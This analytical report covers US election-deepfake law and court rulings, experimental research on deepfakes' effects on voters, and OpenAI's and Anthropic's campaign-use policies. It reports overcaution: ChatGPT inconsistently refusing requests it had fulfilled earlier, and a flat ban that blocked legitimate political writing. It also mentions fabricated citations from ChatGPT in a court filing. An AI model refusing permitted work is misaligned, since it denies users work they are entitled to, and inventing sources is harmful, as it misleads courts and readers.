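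The law's effect on ads still running after 4 October is less clear. MultiState describes the Texas law as a ban on distribution, so releasing an ad early presumably would not protect a campaign that kept paying to show it. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the ad was deceptive. Paxton's campaign could argue that no reasonable viewer would believe a Senate candidate had rewritten the Bible in crayon. The committee's video would be harder to defend this way, because a politician reading his own posts aloud is believable.

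A short window restricts less speech, but campaigns can plan around it. An AI company that copied the Texas calendar would make a deepfake on 3 October that it would refuse to make the next day, and it could not control when the customer used the file.

Maryland's ban, which took effect on 1 June 2026, applies all year but is narrow in other ways. It covers people who make, use or share deepfakes to spread materially false information, if they act knowingly or recklessly and with a purpose such as influencing how someone votes. The law also requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, but does not define harm. The Kansas Press Association article points out that misleading voters about a candidate is therefore not automatically a violation. A conviction can bring up to five years in prison.

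### Why judges struck down California's laws

The California cases began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as Mr Reagan, posted a fake Kamala Harris ad in which an AI version of her voice calls her a "diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was one, and Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal. Newsom signed two bills on 17 September, and Kohls's lawyers say in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they sued within minutes.

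AB 2839 barred people from distributing election content with realistic digital fakes of a candidate doing or saying something he or she had not, if the fakes were reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It allowed satire and candidates' deepfakes of themselves only with a disclaimer. Anyone who received prohibited content could sue.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck this law down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He found that it regulated speech because of its subject, which triggers strict scrutiny under the First Amendment. The state therefore had to show that the law served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. He also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished deceptive content that hurt a candidate but not deceptive content that helped one. For example, it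 would have covered a fake picture of an empty hall at a candidate's rally but not a fake picture of a large crowd.

California argued that AB 2839 only prevented fraud and defamation, which the First Amendment does not protect. Mendez disagreed. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm was likely. A defamation claim belongs to the person defamed, but AB 2839 let almost anyone sue.

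He did accept that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the New Hampshire robocall as an example. The law failed because the state had narrower options. It could have banned only false statements about when, where and how to vote, allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue, or relied on fact-checking. The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too quickly for the government to counteract, while the plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. California had the burden of showing that such corrections would not work well.

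The law's disclaimer requirement did not save it either. Kohls's lawyers report that the judge thought a compulsory label would "kill the joke", and that he also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's video broke it. This part of the ruling matters outside California because 27 states rely mainly on disclaimers. The court that struck down Hawaii's law also objected to its compulsory disclaimer and its breadth, according to State and Federal Communications (2026). Montana's law covers negative ads, so it is one-sided in the way Mendez criticised. A disclaimer rule would probably have a better chance of surviving in court if it covered both flattering and hostile deepfakes and exempted obvious parody.

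California's other law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to answer a user's report of deceptive election content within 36 hours and to remove or label the content within 72. Mendez rejected this law on different grounds, reasoning that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That federal statute, from 1996, bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez reasoned that removing a post is what publishers do and that labeling one is much like editing it, so a state that punishes a platform for failing to do either is treating it as a publisher.

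The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars California from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble, a video platform. The court did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. California has appealed, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. Kohls's lawyers still list the case as open.

X's brief in that appeal, published by its law firm Cahill (2026), is one side's argument, but some of its examples would be difficult for anyone applying such a rule. In one, Harris's campaign posted a five-second clip of JD Vance saying that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits," cut just before he said "but not me and not Donald Trump." The clip used his real words and needed no AI, but it reversed his point. X also notes that the law penalised platforms for removing too little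 but never for removing too much, so a cautious platform would have removed lawful speech.

A third California law, AB 2355, still requires political committees to disclose in their ads when AI generated or substantially altered them, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*, and neither of Mendez's rulings concerned it. Part of the state's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 and requires disclosure of AI-generated images, whether or not they concern an election. Hawaii has responded similarly, with a new law against using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent.

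### Minnesota's law, still untested

Minnesota's law is broader than those of many states but remains in force, mainly because no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. It criminalizes distributing a deepfake, or agreeing to distribute one, without the consent of the person shown and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. The distributor must know, or have reason to know, that it is a deepfake. The law applies in the 90 days before an election or a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting has started. A state or local candidate who breaks it forfeits the nomination or office.

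Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled post of the Harris video. In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled against both in *Kohls v. Ellison* without reaching the constitutional question. It held that a reasonable person would not believe a video labelled as parody, so the law did not threaten Kohls and he had no standing to sue. Franson had standing, but she had waited more than sixteen months to seek an injunction against a law she had voted for.

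The ruling on Kohls makes Minnesota's ban look a little more like a disclosure law, because a prominent "PARODY" label can take a video outside the definition of a deepfake. The court did not say that any label is enough. A faint "AI GENERATED" in the corner may well fall short, since it discloses how the video was made but not that the event is invented.

Minnesota will eventually have to defend the ban on its merits. Early in the case, it tried to show that corrections and counter-speech cannot keep up with deepfakes, the point on which California lost. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) recounts that the judge threw out one of the state's two expert declarations because it cited articles that ChatGPT had invented. The case is now on hold while the court considers coordinating it with a similar suit by X.

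X has also had trouble showing that the law threatens it. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, the same judge dismissed its Section 230 claim in December 2025 because the company had given no evidence that it distributed deepfakes in order to influence an election. X said it was indifferent to users' motives. Its First Amendment claim survived. X then amended its complaint, and Minnesota has asked the judge to dismiss the amended version, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports.

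### What a company may refuse, and what it may have to answer for

The First Amendment limits how governments can restrict speech, but it does not bind private companies. A state that banned all AI-generated ads for or against a candidate would almost certainly lose in court, while OpenAI is free to refuse to make such ads at scale and already does so. A company could also adopt most of AB 2839 as its own policy, including the parts that Mendez found too broad, and a campaign that disliked the policy could go to a competitor.

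The closest precedent on whether a state could force an AI company to serve campaigns is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court case about social platforms' freedom to choose which posts they carry. In *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, aiforlawyers reads the case as barring states from overriding platforms' editorial choices unless the law meets the strictest constitutional test. Declining to generate an image is not quite the same as arranging other people's posts, and the rulings on California's and Minnesota's laws do not address the difference. But a model provider's case for being free to refuse seems at least as strong as a platform's, because the state would be forcing it to produce the message itself.

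An AI provider is probably more exposed to liability than a platform. Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that another party provided, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. A platform such as X does not make the videos its users upload, but when a consultant types a one-line description and a model produces thirty seconds of a senator talking, a court could easily find that the model's owner helped create the video.

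For now, the state election laws described here place duties mainly on whoever makes, sponsors or distributes the ad. Those that require intent to sway an election would be hard to apply to a provider, which usually doesn't know what the file is for. MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* predicted that states would begin to extend such duties to generative AI platforms. Minnesota has done so outside elections, with a ban on tools that create fake nude images of real people. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) that xAI sued days before the law took effect, and that in September 2026 a court refused for the second time to block it. As with Franson, the judge counted the company's delay against it, so the ruling is weak evidence that the law is constitutional. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota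 Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought the ban would be much easier to defend than California's election law because it does not touch political speech.

AI companies cannot rely much on the law to stop misleading campaign ads. Many of those that ran in 2026 were legal where and when they appeared, including the unlabelled deepfakes of Jon Ossoff in Georgia. Companies can go further than the states, but some of the objections to California's law are practical as well as constitutional. If the state's lawyers could not say whether a well-known parody broke the law, an AI company's reviewer with a minute to decide would do no better with the same wording.

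### The bill in Congress

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, or S. 1213, would create the missing federal rule. OpenAI, which supports the bill, says it would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates in federal election activity. Because the duty would fall on distributors, it would affect OpenAI's customers far more than OpenAI. The bill would cover the congressional candidates whom Louisiana's law leaves out, and Section 230's bar on conflicting state laws would not apply to it. But the First Amendment limits Congress as well as California, and California used the same term, "materially deceptive."

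If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Axios reported in August that House Democrats planned to push legislation on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power. Democrats won both chambers in November, but they will still need the signature of Donald Trump, who has posted deepfakes of his opponents.

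## What campaign-made synthetic media does to voters

A deepfake of a candidate can do harm in at least four ways. Voters may believe something false about the candidate, or they may like the candidate less even though they know the footage is fake. Politicians can more easily dismiss damaging but genuine recordings as fake. People may also come to trust news and elections less. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a disclaimer might correct a false belief without reducing the dislike.

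### False beliefs about a candidate

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether deepfakes fool people more often than older kinds of falsehood do. They made new deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, and ran experiments with 5,750 people. Participants saw, heard or read about an invented scandal involving Senator Elizabeth Warren. The video deceived 42 percent of those who saw it, about the same as the audio (44 percent) and the text (42 percent), according to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, a summary of the work.

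Two other experiments had similar results. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish test that used plausible but damaging stories about Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. The fakes could deceive people, but may not have worked better than plain text. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims as text, as AI-generated stills or as real video taken out of context. The visuals had no consistent advantage over text, except for the real video about the war in Ukraine. The other topic was a missing airliner, so this experiment is weaker evidence about candidates.

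By contrast, Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025), a study of 2,085 participants, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. The studies may disagree partly because of what they measured, since people can believe a headline and a video equally often and still react more strongly to the video. But Barari and his colleagues also measured attitudes to Warren, and video hurt her only slightly more than the other formats did. Dan used several fakes, so her result does not depend on one clip. Video probably hurts a reputation more than text making the same claim, but how much more is unsettled.

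Video generators have also improved since researchers made the clips in these experiments, so the figure could now be higher than 42 percent. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study in which people rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos.

If text deceives as well as video, it is fair to ask why AI video should have special rules. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University told Michigan Public that lawmakers worried about deception shouldn't care whether the maker used AI, Photoshop or an actor. That seems right for a legislature. A model provider's position differs because it controls only what its own tools produce, and because AI video that is no more persuasive per viewing could still do more harm overall if it lets a campaign make ten convincing videos for what one used to cost.

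All of these experiments on politicians used invented scandals. None tested a deepfake that recites a politician's real words, as the Republican Senate committee's video of Chuck Schumer did. Viewers of that ad could be right about what Schumer said but wrong about how he said it, and a survey question about whether the event happened would not detect that error.

### Dislike without belief

In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues examine how deepfakes affect viewers who are not fooled. Petrova (2026) describes the experiment in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In 2021 the team recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and surveyed them three times within a week. Some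 watched a genuine political speech and others a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

Participants in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. The politicians' own supporters reacted most strongly, mainly because opponents already had low opinions of them. Americans who saw the Pelosi clip twice lowered their opinion of her further, although they found it no more believable the second time. The deepfakes did not change participants' views of the riot itself.

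These averages don't rule out that a minority believed the clip and accounted for most of the drop. The fact-checks are better evidence that something other than belief contributed to it. Some participants read a point-by-point correction right after the video, which made them more certain that the footage was fake, but their ratings of the politician did not recover. If false belief had caused the drop, the correction should have reversed at least some of it.

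Dan found that journalists' fact-checks did reduce the harm from her fake scandals. The two results may be compatible. Someone who believed a politician took a bribe has a reason to think better of that politician after learning it never happened, but few viewers believed the Pelosi speech, so there was little false belief to correct.

The dislike had largely faded by the end of the week. But the participants saw the clip once or twice in a survey, while a campaign can show its ad for a month. It can also release the ad three days before the vote, when a week's fading would come too late to help the target. The clips had visible glitches and voice actors, and their content was wildly out of character. A subtler fake might be believed more, and its effect might fade less.

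A less plausible deepfake is not necessarily less harmful. In another experiment with 1,187 Americans and Dutch people, a realistic deepfake with plausible content was much more credible than those with implausible content, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician. A usage policy that prohibits only deepfakes that would fool a reasonable viewer may therefore allow the ones that hurt the target most.

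It is less clear that a company should prevent this harm. Campaigns have always tried to make voters dislike the other candidate, and cartoons do it without deceiving anyone. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that Barari and his colleagues' deepfakes caused about as much dislike as negative campaign ads. A rule against synthetic media that merely lower a candidate's standing would therefore stop campaigns from doing with AI what they may already do with a camera.

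### Denying a genuine recording

The "liar's dividend" is the advantage a politician gains by falsely dismissing a real scandal as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) summarise several of their own studies of it in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*. They found that such a denial can raise public support for the politician across the political spectrum, not only among supporters of one party or person.

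But the denial was less believable against video than against a written report. The politicians in these studies gained most where deepfakes were least relevant, which suggests that the dividend comes mainly from the old tactic of denying written news reports. That commentary dates from May 2024, however, and voters who have since seen synthetic senators in campaign ads have more reason to believe that a damaging video might be fake. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison since those ads became common.

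Franziska Marquart of the University of Copenhagen and her colleagues tested how long an accusation of misinformation or disinformation affects an authentic video's credibility. They showed people a video message and told some of them that it was misinformation or disinformation; 788 people completed both rounds of the experiment. The accusation made the video less credible, even when it came some time after the video, and the effect was still present three days later. It did not change participants' views on the policy discussed in the video, and participants found the accusation of disinformation less credible than the milder accusation of misinformation. The video was a policy message rather than evidence of a scandal, so the results might differ for a politician with more to lose.

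When Barari and colleagues asked people to sort real political videos from fake ones, partisanship distorted judgements of the real videos more than judgements of the fakes. Some supporters of a politician caught on camera are thus already inclined to doubt the recording, and a denial gives them an excuse to dismiss it.

### Trust in general

Gueorguieva and colleagues conclude from earlier research that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how voters see any single candidate. Both parts of this conclusion are questionable. Experiments by Dan and by Hameleers and his colleagues found that deepfakes did damage individual politicians, at least for a few days, and the evidence for a loss of general trust is thin given how often the claim is made.

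One experiment used a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama that was made as a warning and ends by revealing that it is fake. Researchers cut the ending and tested the edited video on a representative sample of 2,005 people. They found no evidence that it misled participants, but it left many unsure whether it was real, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The researchers randomly assigned which version people saw but could not assign who became unsure, so people who already distrusted social media may simply have been more likely to doubt the clip.

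*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) tested whether reading about deceptive uses of AI lowers trust in elections. Americans who read a short text about campaigns that had used AI to deceive rated elections no less fair than a control group that read nothing, though they were more likely to feel that they were losing control over their own lives. The paper nevertheless claims in its discussion that AI deception "erodes public trust", which its measure of electoral fairness does not support. The claim may still be true, since trust could wear away over years of such ads, and reading a paragraph in a survey is a poor way to detect that.

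### When it matters who made the deepfake

A clip can create false belief or dislike no matter who publishes it, but a mainstream campaign has money to show it repeatedly and choose who sees it. A second viewing of the Pelosi deepfake did further damage, and a campaign can pay for many viewings. In *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Tom Dobber and his Dutch colleagues found that aiming a deepfake at a particular group strengthened its effect, though only in a smaller group than they had expected. But a rival's name on an ad may make viewers more sceptical from the start.

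In the liar's dividend, the known figure is the politician who issues the denial, and it makes little difference whether the fakes that make the denial plausible came from a party or a troll farm. Fakes from either source could also reduce general trust. Those from a party might do more to convince voters that nothing in politics is genuine, but none of these experiments compared the two.

However, voters can punish a campaign at the polls for deceiving them with AI only if they know which campaign did it. This limits the argument against company rules, which is that an AI company can leave the matter to voters if they turn against deceptive campaigns.

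### Whether voters punish the sponsor

Voters dislike campaign deepfakes. In April 2024, Jungherr and colleagues asked 1,199 Americans about fifteen uses of AI in campaigns. Seventy-two percent were worried by deepfakes that attack an opponent, and 68 percent thought they violated the norms of campaigning. The figures were nearly the same for deceptive deepfakes that promote the campaign's own candidate. For harmless deepfakes, 56 percent were worried and 57 percent thought they violated norms.

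The researchers then tested whether this disapproval makes people like the party less. In June 2024 they recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, some about the same conduct by Republicans, and the rest read nothing. Partisans who read about their own side were more likely to say that it had broken the norms, but they did not like their party any less. Opponents and independents didn't lower their ratings either. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to dismiss rather than just undetected, ruled out a substantial shift in any group.

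Demand for regulation rose instead. In the team's other experiment, with 1,985 people, 38 percent of those who had read about deceptive campaigns agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately, compared with 29 percent of the control group. Democrats in the partisan experiment also became more supportive of a ban, whichever party had deceived voters. A campaign that deceives voters with AI can therefore keep whatever it gains while the AI industry takes the blame. This gives AI companies a selfish reason to restrict such ads that their political customers do not share.

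These experiments probably understate the risk to a sponsor, because participants read brief descriptions instead of watching an ad, and rated parties instead of the candidate who had approved the deepfake. A deepfake may do more harm to a little-known candidate for Congress, whom voters may know only from a few ads, than to a party whose reputation was built over decades. Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reports evidence that candidates can lose support when a label reveals their use of AI. Fear of a penalty can restrain campaigns even where the penalty would be slight, as it seems to have restrained some of the creators Daepp and colleagues interviewed.

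A survey experiment also leaves out the opponent's reply. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an ad in which James Talarico walks through a warehouse of television sets playing the attacks on him. He denies their claims one by one and says that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another of his ads carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI." Democrats were betting they could persuade voters that the use of AI showed Republicans couldn't be trusted. Such a campaign might produce the penalty that the experiment's single paragraph did not, though no one has measured whether it did. For now, the better evidence is against relying on voters to punish the sponsors.

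### Reading the 2026 results

Individual election results are weak evidence of whether AI ads work, because nobody knows how the vote would have gone without the ads. *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising* (Amos, 2026) recounts that Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor, appeared in an AI ad as a gladiator in front of a coliseum crowd that included his rival, Xavier Becerra, and lost. But a Republican running statewide in California starts far behind. Gueorguieva and her colleagues note that a candidate for mayor in Louisiana named a deepfake ad against him as one of the reasons for his defeat, though a losing candidate has an obvious motive to blame a fake.

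Adding up all the races does not solve the problem, because Republicans and their allies ran about four-fifths of the AI-made ads that researchers found in 2026, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Comparing candidates who used AI ads with those who did not therefore largely means comparing Republicans with Democrats in a bad year for Republicans. If an AI ad adds one point to a candidate's result and the national mood takes away five, he finishes four points worse than he would have in a neutral year without the ad, and the ad appears to have failed even though it helped him.

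Campaigns also choose where to run these ads. They may spend most in close races or risk a shocking video when they are already losing, and either choice would distort the comparison. In Texas, the vote reflected the deepfakes of Talarico, his replies and everything else that happened in the race. The $137 million spent on AI-made ads by mid-October was little more than one percent of the advertising expected for the cycle, so even quite effective ads might not have visibly changed the national result.

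The AI videos from Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles may not have been meant to win votes. FiftyPlusOne speculates that they served mainly to spread among influencers who already liked him. That can attract donors and followers, many of whom cannot vote in the city. An ad like this could help the campaign without changing any votes, or it could mislead many people who live elsewhere.

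A randomised trial during a campaign would give much better evidence. An outside group could randomly assign households to see a deepfake of the candidate it opposes, the same accusation read by a narrator over a photograph, or neither. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of the synthetic performance from that of the accusation. Researchers would need to ask separate questions about what people believe about the candidate, how much they like him, whether they trust genuine footage and how they plan to vote, and repeat those questions some weeks later.

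Two field experiments have studied political influence over longer periods than a single survey session. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports one conducted during the 2024 US campaign, which surveyed participants repeatedly about the presidential candidates and the parties. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an eight-week experiment that tested covert persuasion by AI rather than advertising, so it does not settle how deepfakes affect voters. But the small effect it found is a reason not to assume that results from a single survey session will carry over to a real campaign.

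A persuasive effect measured in a survey could be much smaller in a real campaign. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses the example of a video that moves opinion on immigration by 16 percentage points immediately after viewing. If people saw the video as a YouTube ad and a tenth of that effect remained a day later, it would be 1.6 points, or 0.16 if only a hundredth remained. Effects of that size can decide a close race, but they are hard to detect. To find a one-point difference in vote share between two groups, at the usual statistical standards, a researcher needs about 39,000 voters in each. Surveying the same people before the ad runs greatly reduces that number, because most voters' preferences hardly change and their earlier answers account for most of the variation. Even so, the experiment would have to be far larger than most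 of those described here, and the campaigns best placed to run one have little reason to publish the results.

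## Policies that bar campaign use

A company worried about how campaigns use AI can refuse all requests for electoral advocacy, whether or not the advocacy deceives anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such a ban during the 2024 US election. Anthropic dropped its ban in 2025. OpenAI has kept one but revised it several times, and the version in force in late 2026 does not bar all campaign use.

### How OpenAI's rule changed

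OpenAI's early rules barred political use outright and listed fundraising emails among the forbidden examples, according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a user's question on the company's developer forum. In March 2023 the company narrowed the ban to uses such as producing campaign material in high volumes and exempted "grassroots advocacy campaigns", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here." OpenAI acted on the rule when FiscalNote, a firm that sells data to Washington lobbyists, announced that it would use ChatGPT in the lobbying industry. OpenAI told the firm that it could not advertise this, Semafor reported.

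In January 2024 OpenAI made the rule broader again, announcing that nobody could build applications for political campaigning or lobbying with its models because it was still working out how effective they might be for "personalized persuasion". Its usage policy at the time, which the Mozilla Foundation quotes, barred campaigning and lobbying, explicitly including material aimed at specific demographic groups. A journalist interviewed on Connecticut Public (2024) described the ban as a pause while the company figured out what threats its chatbot might pose to democracy.

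OpenAI began to rely more on the pause in April 2025, when it revised the document that governs how it checks new models for dangers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now address the risk of persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting campaign and lobbying use and monitoring for violations after a model's release. That October, OpenAI merged its rules for different products into a single list. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) put "political campaigning, lobbying" on the same line as election interference and did not define campaigning or lobbying. A campaign that read the text literally would have concluded that it couldn't use ChatGPT even to edit a speech.

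OpenAI published the definition in 2026 on a separate help page. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging", whether written, audio or visual, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, keeps the old two words but links them to this page, so the scope of the rule now depends on the help page. The new policy also lets OpenAI exempt individual partners from some of its restrictions. The only example it gives is national security and law enforcement work, but the wording does not prevent a party from requesting an exemption.

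OpenAI's reason for the ban has changed along with its scope. In 2024 the company was waiting to learn how persuasive its tools were, which research could in principle establish. In 2026 it wants to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI", and nobody can measure when they have adapted.

### What the 2026 guidance allows

Campaigns may use OpenAI's tools for nearly all their office work, including memos, briefings, event logistics, coding, legal compliance and poll summaries. They can also get help with speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. OpenAI separately lists translation as a permitted task.

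Under the guidance, nobody may use the tools to:

- produce campaign messages at scale, in any medium;
- automate outreach, or link messages to another company's distribution software;
- work out which voter or donor should get which message;
- run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public;
- make fake endorsements, fake voter letters or deceptive synthetic media.

OpenAI's restrictions bar campaigns from using its tools to tailor messages to individuals or segments of the electorate, even if an employee checks each message before it goes out. The restrictions apply to every user, whether a candidate, a super PAC, a freelance consultant or a retired teacher who supports a school levy, so OpenAI does not have to find out who its customers are working for.

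### Three requests

Suppose a candidate wants a thirty-second script that she will read on camera, attacking her opponent's record on road repairs. OpenAI permits this because a person delivers the message, even if a model wrote the whole script and the ad will reach a million people. If her campaign instead feeds the script into a clone of her voice, no person delivers it and the permission no longer clearly applies, even though she has agreed to every word.

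Next, her campaign asks for one attack image, a cartoon of a sinking ship with the opponent's name on the hull. It deceives nobody and shows no real person, so the OpenAI rule against using someone's likeness in ways that could confuse viewers does not apply. Whether the request is allowed depends on whether one picture can be "scaled", and the guidance supports both answers. Under the guidance, campaigns should ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled content or automates distribution, and one hand-typed request is hardly a workflow. But the examples of prohibited uses include the "creation or automated distribution" of posts, which would include a single cartoon on the campaign's Facebook page.

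"Scaled" could mean the number of versions, the number of people who see them, or how little human work goes into each. A billboard of the ship would be one version that took a good deal of human work and reached perhaps a million people. Malfacini's 2023 explanation and the phrase "high volumes" in that year's rule support counting versions, which is also the only one of the three measures that OpenAI can easily see. On that reading the cartoon is allowed, though a cautious consultant who read the list of examples would still assume it was not.

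ChatGPT has been no more consistent. The Washington Post tested it in the summer of 2026, and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the results. The chatbot sometimes wrote a fundraising email for a particular candidate, then refused the same prompt later that day. Some of this inconsistency comes from the ordinary randomness of language models, but the rule also gives them little guidance on a request for a single email.

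The third request is for fifty versions of an advertisement. If each one addresses a different group, such as mothers, veterans or renters, OpenAI bars the request even if the campaign manager approves all fifty. Other sets of fifty are harder to classify. The campaign might want the same ad in several languages, which resembles both permitted translation and adapting a message at scale. Or it might want fifty short scripts for the candidate to record for fifty towns. She would deliver each one herself, as the permission for scripts requires, but each would also be written for a segment of voters.

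The limit is also easy to get around. Fifty volunteers can each ask for one image without any of them producing images at scale. Or a designer can generate one picture with ChatGPT and make the other forty-nine in editing software. OpenAI could reduce the confusion, though perhaps not the evasion, by publishing a numerical limit or by stating that it allows individual images made at a person's request but not sets of variants for different audiences.

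### Anthropic's ban and its withdrawal

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June that year, prohibited customers from promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position", or soliciting votes, money or public support for a political entity. It had no threshold of scale, so a single leaflet would violate it. Taken literally, it also covered an opinion article in favour of a carbon tax.

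The company's experience offers little guidance on images, however, because its model, Claude, produced only text in 2024. Anthropic therefore never had to decide whether to allow an image like the sinking ship. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described the text-only output as eliminating the risk of election deepfakes, but a consultant could still have violated the ban by using Claude to write the voiceover for someone else's deepfake.

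Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced the end of the ban that August. Users had complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, so from 15 September the company would bar only uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or targeted voters and campaigns. Anthropic still described AI's influence on democratic processes as a prominent risk, and it published no figures on how much legitimate work the ban had blocked or how much misuse it had prevented.

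Anthropic has since loosened its limits further by removing a specific prohibition on personalised vote targeting in November 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Its *Usage Policy* now permits campaigning that does not deceive. Both companies thus found a flat ban too broad, and Anthropic dropped the category while OpenAI narrowed it.

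### The case for a ban

A company that bans campaign use doesn't have to judge what is true. FactCheck.org needed a long article to check one ad, Ken Paxton's crayon ad. A reviewer handling thousands of requests can't do that for each one, but can usually decide in seconds whether a picture argues for or against a candidate. A ban can also stop ads that a rule against deception might miss, such as deepfakes that damage a politician without fooling many viewers.

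Even with a ban on campaign use, OpenAI has to judge what counts as advocacy, and its definition includes implied advocacy. A picture of a crumbling classroom captioned "Our kids deserve better" is implied advocacy if a school funding measure is on the ballot, but a charity appeal in a year without one. OpenAI also still has to judge truth in some cases, because its policies prohibit deceit and impersonation by people who have nothing to do with a campaign.

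A ban also applies the same rule to every party. No employee has to announce that one side's ad misleads and the other's does not, a decision many people would attribute to the employee's politics. For now, a ban restricts Republicans more, because they and their allies make most of the AI ads. That is a weak reason to prefer a rule against deception, which would also fall hardest on whichever party made more deepfakes and would require the company to justify its decision on each ad.

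Uneven enforcement is a bigger threat to neutrality. In July and August the Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers for a woman running for office, and it wrote several. Around the start of September it refused the same prompt because it could not target political persuasion at a demographic group. If one campaign had asked in July and its rival in September, the rival would have had reason to complain of unequal treatment, even though the rule applies to everyone.

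OpenAI relies on the argument about time. A company can easily reverse a refusal once society has settled what it will accept, but nobody can undo an ad that misled people the weekend before a vote. This was a persuasive reason for caution in January 2024, when nobody knew what that year's elections would bring, but it has become less persuasive each year. Greenwood reports that the Wesleyan Media Project identified less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle and more than $137 million by October 2026. OpenAI had some form of campaign ban throughout that period, while campaigns worked out their own norms, partly with tools from companies that did not wait for society to settle the question.

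Voters seem to have made up their minds about the worst cases. Greenwood cites a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, in which 95 percent of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. The association's Julie Sweet summarized the message as "Don't use AI to deceive me". But 84 percent also objected to a campaign generating a voice that sounds like its own candidate. A campaign can do that with the candidate's full consent and without misleading anyone about the candidate's views, so public opinion may support a rule that covers more than deception. The survey gives no reason to keep waiting for a norm on attack deepfakes, and if OpenAI wants its ban on campaign use to be temporary, it needs to name the evidence that would end the ban.

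### Honest work and small budgets

Harry Dunn's ad showed a carnival game with golden basketballs, and Bruce Blakeman's featured a Tooth Fairy who was short of money. Neither misled anyone, but OpenAI's rule bars both if "scaled" includes single ads. The company allows many other campaign tasks, which helps office staff but does much less for people who make synthetic media, because almost every image, recording or video that a campaign produces is meant for voters.

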